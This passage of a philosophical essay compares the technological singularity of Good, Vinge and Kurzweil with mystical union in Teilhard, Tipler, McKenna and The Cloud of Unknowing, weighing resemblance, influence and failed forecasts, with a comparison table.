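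Evidence can also count against some of the technological claims, but the same is true of some religious and mystical ones. Lindsey's forty years ran out in 1988 and McKenna's date passed in 2012, and their forecasts failed at least as clearly as Good's. Vinge's claim that people cannot foresee what follows the singularity cannot be checked in advance. Tipler's theory included both a physical mechanism and God. These differences separate an intelligence explosion from contemplative union quite well, but they don't separate every futurist from every religious writer.

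### Kurzweil on God

Kurzweil is a harder case because he uses religious language himself. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he called technological progress "fundamentally a spiritual process". He explained that people have described God as infinite intelligence, creativity, beauty and love, and that evolution makes intelligence, beauty and creativity grow exponentially. *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (Steinhart, 2008) quotes his conclusion, from his 2005 book, that evolution "moves inexorably toward our conception of God, albeit never reaching this ideal". He also expects intelligence to fill the universe until the universe itself wakes up, which he calls "about as close to God as I can imagine" in a comment quoted in Philosophy Now's review of the book, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*.

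Kurzweil describes intelligence as moving "toward" infinity but "never reaching" it. His exponential curves never reach infinity, but they don't get any closer to it either, because every finite number falls infinitely short. The universe he imagines, which performs 10⁹⁰ calculations a second, would be no nearer to infinite intelligence than a pocket calculator is. A contemplative who reports union with God, by contrast, claims to have reached the infinite.

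Kurzweil also has no measured trend for love or beauty. He has good data on how much computing a dollar buys, but making a computer a thousand times faster does not make it more loving. His claim that evolution moves toward greater love is a hope that his data do not support.

The writer George Gilder described Kurzweil's views as a substitute for lost religious faith. Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book that he could see the similarities but had not been looking for a substitute. He said that he had begun studying trends to time his inventions, and that accepting the singularity was "not a matter of faith but one of understanding".

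This is a good reply to the charge that Kurzweil's forecast rests on religion. A doctor may predict from a blood test that a patient will recover, and also thank God for it. Someone who doesn't believe in God can still check the blood test. Similarly, removing every mention of God from Kurzweil's book wouldn't change the date or the billionfold gain in machine intelligence. But the reply explains only how he came to his view. It doesn't support his claims about love and beauty, or rule out the possibility that hope is part of why he has kept the date.

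### Whether the likeness counts against the forecast

A forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some scientists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like the creation story in Genesis, but later evidence supported a hot, dense beginning. Forecasts that have nothing to do with religion can also fail, as when a share price does not rise as an analyst predicted.

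The likeness between the two senses matters more if it suggests that people believe the forecast because they want it to be true. Krüger reports that in the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a professor at MIT, collected her colleagues' predictions of when technology would make people immortal. Nearly all expected it within their own lifetimes, when they would be about 70. Dates based on the state of technology should not depend on when the forecaster was born.

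Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later studied 257 predictions about AI. According to Krüger, most of the dates fell 15 to 20 years after the prediction, and experts disagreed with each other as much as non-experts did. Armstrong and Sotala also looked for Maes's pattern and did not find it, though the predictions they studied were about AI, not immortality. Kurzweil doesn't fit the pattern very well either. He will turn 97 in 2045, although Krüger says he was taking 150 vitamin pills a day in the hope of living that long.

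Wishful thinking is a reason to discount a forecaster's opinion, but not the evidence he offers. If a farmer who badly needs rain says it will rain tomorrow, his neighbours may reasonably ignore his feeling about the clouds, but they should still look at his barometer.

Thelot compares warnings about superintelligence with a list of predicted dates for the apocalypse. Every past date on such a list must be a failed prediction, because nobody would be left to record a success. The list is still a good reason to distrust people who calculate the end from scripture, since their method has failed so often, but it is much weaker evidence against a warning based on tests of what machines can do.

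### Influence and mere likeness

Influence between writers is easier to show from a peculiar detail they share than from a general likeness. Two maps may show the same coastline simply because both are accurate, but if both show the same street that doesn't exist, one mapmaker has probably copied the other, or both have copied a third.

Barrow and Tipler took the name "Omega Point" from Teilhard and said so. Steinhart argues that ideas from their version passed to Moravec and other transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. He also argues that Kurzweil holds a weaker version. In his view, many transhumanists use Teilhard's ideas without knowing where they came from. He notes that Bostrom's detailed history of the movement mentions Teilhard only once.

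The evidence that Kurzweil drew on Teilhard is weaker. Steinhart writes that the stages in Teilhard's account of evolution closely resemble Kurzweil's six epochs, but he created part of this resemblance by dividing Teilhard's account into those epochs. He also replaced Teilhard's "consciousness" with "computation", because he thought Teilhard's view that even atoms have some kind of mind was obsolete. These changes were reasonable given Steinhart's aim of making Teilhard useful to modern readers, but the resulting resemblance doesn't show that Kurzweil got the stages from Teilhard. Kurzweil could have arrived at similar stages independently, since anyone who tells the history of the universe in order will probably go from matter to life, then to brains and tools.

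Kurzweil and Teilhard also expect different endings. Kurzweil wants intelligence to spread through space, while Steinhart reports that Teilhard considered this a dead end and expected humanity to leave the Earth "spiritually". Steinhart calls the moment of departure the "Teilhardian Singularity", but Teilhard called it a critical point and identified it with the return of Christ.

The theologian Ilia Delio rejects Steinhart's reading. In a passage in P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism*, she writes that Teilhard did not seek to transcend biological limits through technology "but to deepen the whole biological process of life". She may be right about his aim, but he did welcome technology as a means. Steinhart quotes him looking forward to the control of heredity and praising computers for increasing the "speed of thought". Lambert (2020), in *Teilhard de Chardin et le « transhumain »*, finds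 that some of Teilhard's language resembles the transhumanists', but that his emphasis on charity and the human person could correct some of transhumanism's dangerous tendencies.

"Trans-human" has changed its meaning too. Steinhart explains that Teilhard used it for the state beyond the critical point, which transhumanists would now call "posthuman". A reader who came across the word in Teilhard's books today would often misunderstand it.

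Readers can also connect two ideas that their authors developed separately. Pinchbeck (2005), in *A Future Worth Having*, recalls first meeting the idea of an approaching "Technological Singularity" in McKenna's work. McKenna had written that all our toolmaking "implies our belief in an ultimate tool", which Pinchbeck took to be a device that would turn the soul outward and the body inward. This is good evidence that one reader reached the technological idea through a mystical writer, but not that Vinge or Kurzweil did. Vinge said he had borrowed the word from mathematics.

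Pinchbeck then read Kurzweil and decided "to dismiss" his version. He preferred the teaching of Nisargadatta Maharaj, a Hindu guru, that the world and the self are already "one and perfect" and that only our attitude is faulty. If that is true, neither a singularity nor faster computers can bring the world closer to perfection. So Pinchbeck, who knew both ideas and was sympathetic to mysticism, thought they were opposed.

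Other writers look for the idea's origins in the wider culture. Geraci traces the promise of salvation through technology to Christian theology in a later book, extracted in ThePrint as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman emphasizes Hegel's role. Hegel reinterpreted Luther's theology and saw humanity as the means by which spirit becomes fully aware of itself. Bess finds that Kurzweil, like Hegel and Teilhard, believes the universe is growing toward a built-in goal, as an acorn grows into an oak. Krüger adds the American idea of the frontier, a boundary that pioneers must cross, which politicians and science-fiction writers later applied to science and space.

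All of them may be partly right, since Kurzweil lives in a culture that contains all these ideas, and it is hard to say which ideas he needed. For example, he grew up a Unitarian, and American Universalists had declared in 1803 that God would finally restore the whole human family to happiness. But Krüger warns against tracing Kurzweil's promise of immortality for everyone to his upbringing, because other futurists reached the same conclusion.

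Even proof that one idea influenced another would not show that the two are the same. Chemists inherited flasks, furnaces and distillation from alchemists, but they are not looking for the philosopher's stone.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main uses. Its fifth column concerns what people can know about the later state before it arrives.

| Use | Who or what changes | Cause | Date | Can people know the far side? | What would refute it |
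|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him | The human race | Accelerating technology | None | Not stated | Nothing definite |
| Good | Machines, then society | Machines that design better machines | By 2000 | Very little | No such machine by 2000 (this happened) |
| Vinge | The minds that drive progress | Technology that creates greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Hardly at all | No such intelligence by the end of 2030 |
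| Kurzweil | People and their machines | Exponential growth in computing | 2045 | In part | No merger, or far too little computing power, in 2045 |
| The doomsday equation | The size of the population | Cooperation that raises the growth rate | November 2026 | Not from the equation | Growth slower than the formula (this happened) |
| Altman | AI research, then daily life | AI that helps to improve AI | Already begun | In part | Depends on which meaning he intends |
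| The *Cloud* and Rolle | One soul | Grace, with prayer | None | By love, not by thought | No agreed test |
| Ibn Arabi's *fardiyya* | Nothing, since it is a prophet's rank | God | None | Does not apply | No agreed test |
| Teilhard | Humanity | Growing complexity, and the attraction of God | None | In outline | Human extinction first |
| Tipler | The universe and everyone who has ever lived | Gravity, with life steering | Billions of years from now | In outline, from physics | Expansion that never stops |
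| McKenna | Humanity, and perhaps the universe | The pull of the end on the past | 21 December 2012 | No | The next day (it came) |

By the strictest standard, two uses match only if they refer to the same thing. Kurzweil's singularity, which would change people and machines in 2045, cannot be the same event as Rolle's love, which would change a recluse in fourteenth-century Yorkshire. Tipler comes closest to a match, but the singularity he identifies with God is the final state of the universe, not the technological one.

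The technological and mystical senses would differ even if each soul's union were part of one great process that technology will complete, because a part is not the whole. Someone who thinks the senses are one idea could propose such a process, and Teilhard might have agreed, but the experiences of individual contemplatives are not evidence that it exists.

Under the looser standard, the two senses need only share a description, and the most promising one is "a state that ordinary human understanding cannot reach". Vinge and the *Cloud* author might both accept those words but mean different things by them. Vinge thinks people are not intelligent enough to understand this state, but a greater mind would be. The *Cloud* author says that neither people nor angels can ever comprehend God through the power of knowing, but they can through the power of love. On his view, a machine a billion times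 more intelligent than all of humanity would be no more able to comprehend God than an ordinary person, and less able if it could not love.

Krüger mentions a similar comparison by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot. Kurzweil wrote that the singularity is like the sun, which is "hard to look at directly". Proudfoot compared this to Anselm of Canterbury, who wrote in the eleventh century that the light in which God dwells was too bright for the eye of his soul. But the sun is a common image for anything people find hard to face. The French writer La Rochefoucauld, who was not describing mystical union, said in the seventeenth century that nobody can stare at the sun or at death.

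Kurzweil and Teilhard are closer to sharing a description. Both might accept "the stage of evolution at which human minds join together and surpass their present limits", but they would disagree about what draws the minds together. Cole-Turner observes that Kurzweil's god-like intelligence is as much an effect of the process as a cause of it, whereas Teilhard's Omega already exists and attracts everything else. Their ideas partly match, but Teilhard is writing about the end of history, not about an individual's experience of prayer.

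The weakest standard, shared features, is easy to meet, but different pairs of writers meet it in different ways. Kurzweil and Lindsey both describe a series of stages and set a deadline. Von Foerster's equation and McKenna's theory both reach infinity on a definite day. Teilhard and *The Cloud of Unknowing* both describe a union in which the two sides remain distinct. These likenesses don't show that the writers share one idea, because two writers who each resemble a third may not resemble each other. Kurzweil resembles Teilhard and Teilhard resembles the *Cloud*, but Kurzweil and the *Cloud* have very little in common.

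### Machines without union, and union without machines

Suppose that in 2040 computers begin to design better computers, faster each time, until they reach the limits of physics. They cure diseases and prove theorems that no human can follow, but they have no inner experience and don't alter anyone's brain. People remain as greedy, kind and devout as before, and monks who felt far from God before 2040 still feel far from him.

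If machines that feel nothing and love nobody designed ever more intelligent machines, Good would call it an intelligence explosion, and Vinge would call it a singularity. Neither Rolle nor the *Cloud* author would count any of it as union with God. Kurzweil could say that such intelligence is spiritual in itself, but few contemplatives would understand the word that way.

Suppose that God exists and that a planet never develops technology beyond the plough. A woman there lives alone and prays for twenty years, and God joins her will to his. She can't describe the experience, and her neighbours notice only that she has become more patient with them. She would have reached what *The Cloud of Unknowing* describes, but the planet would never have a singularity in Vinge's or Kurzweil's sense.

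These cases show that the definitions differ, since each can be satisfied without the other. They don't by themselves settle whether the two senses refer to one thing. Early astronomers could imagine the morning star going out while the evening star still shone, because they didn't yet know that both were Venus.

Astronomers found that the orbit of one planet, Venus, explained where both the morning star and the evening star appeared. Nobody has found similar evidence that the technological and mystical senses of "singularity" refer to the same thing, and the historical record suggests that they don't. People reported union with God for many centuries before anyone built a computer. If even one of those reports was true, union has already happened without a technological singularity.

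A technological singularity and a mystical one could happen together. Suppose that one day in 2045 machines begin to improve themselves without limit and everyone on Earth feels at one with God. People would have good reason to suspect a connection, but the connection might be that the machines caused the feeling by stimulating everyone's brain. An investigator would have to study the machines to find out whether they were still improving, but that study would not show whether God was present.
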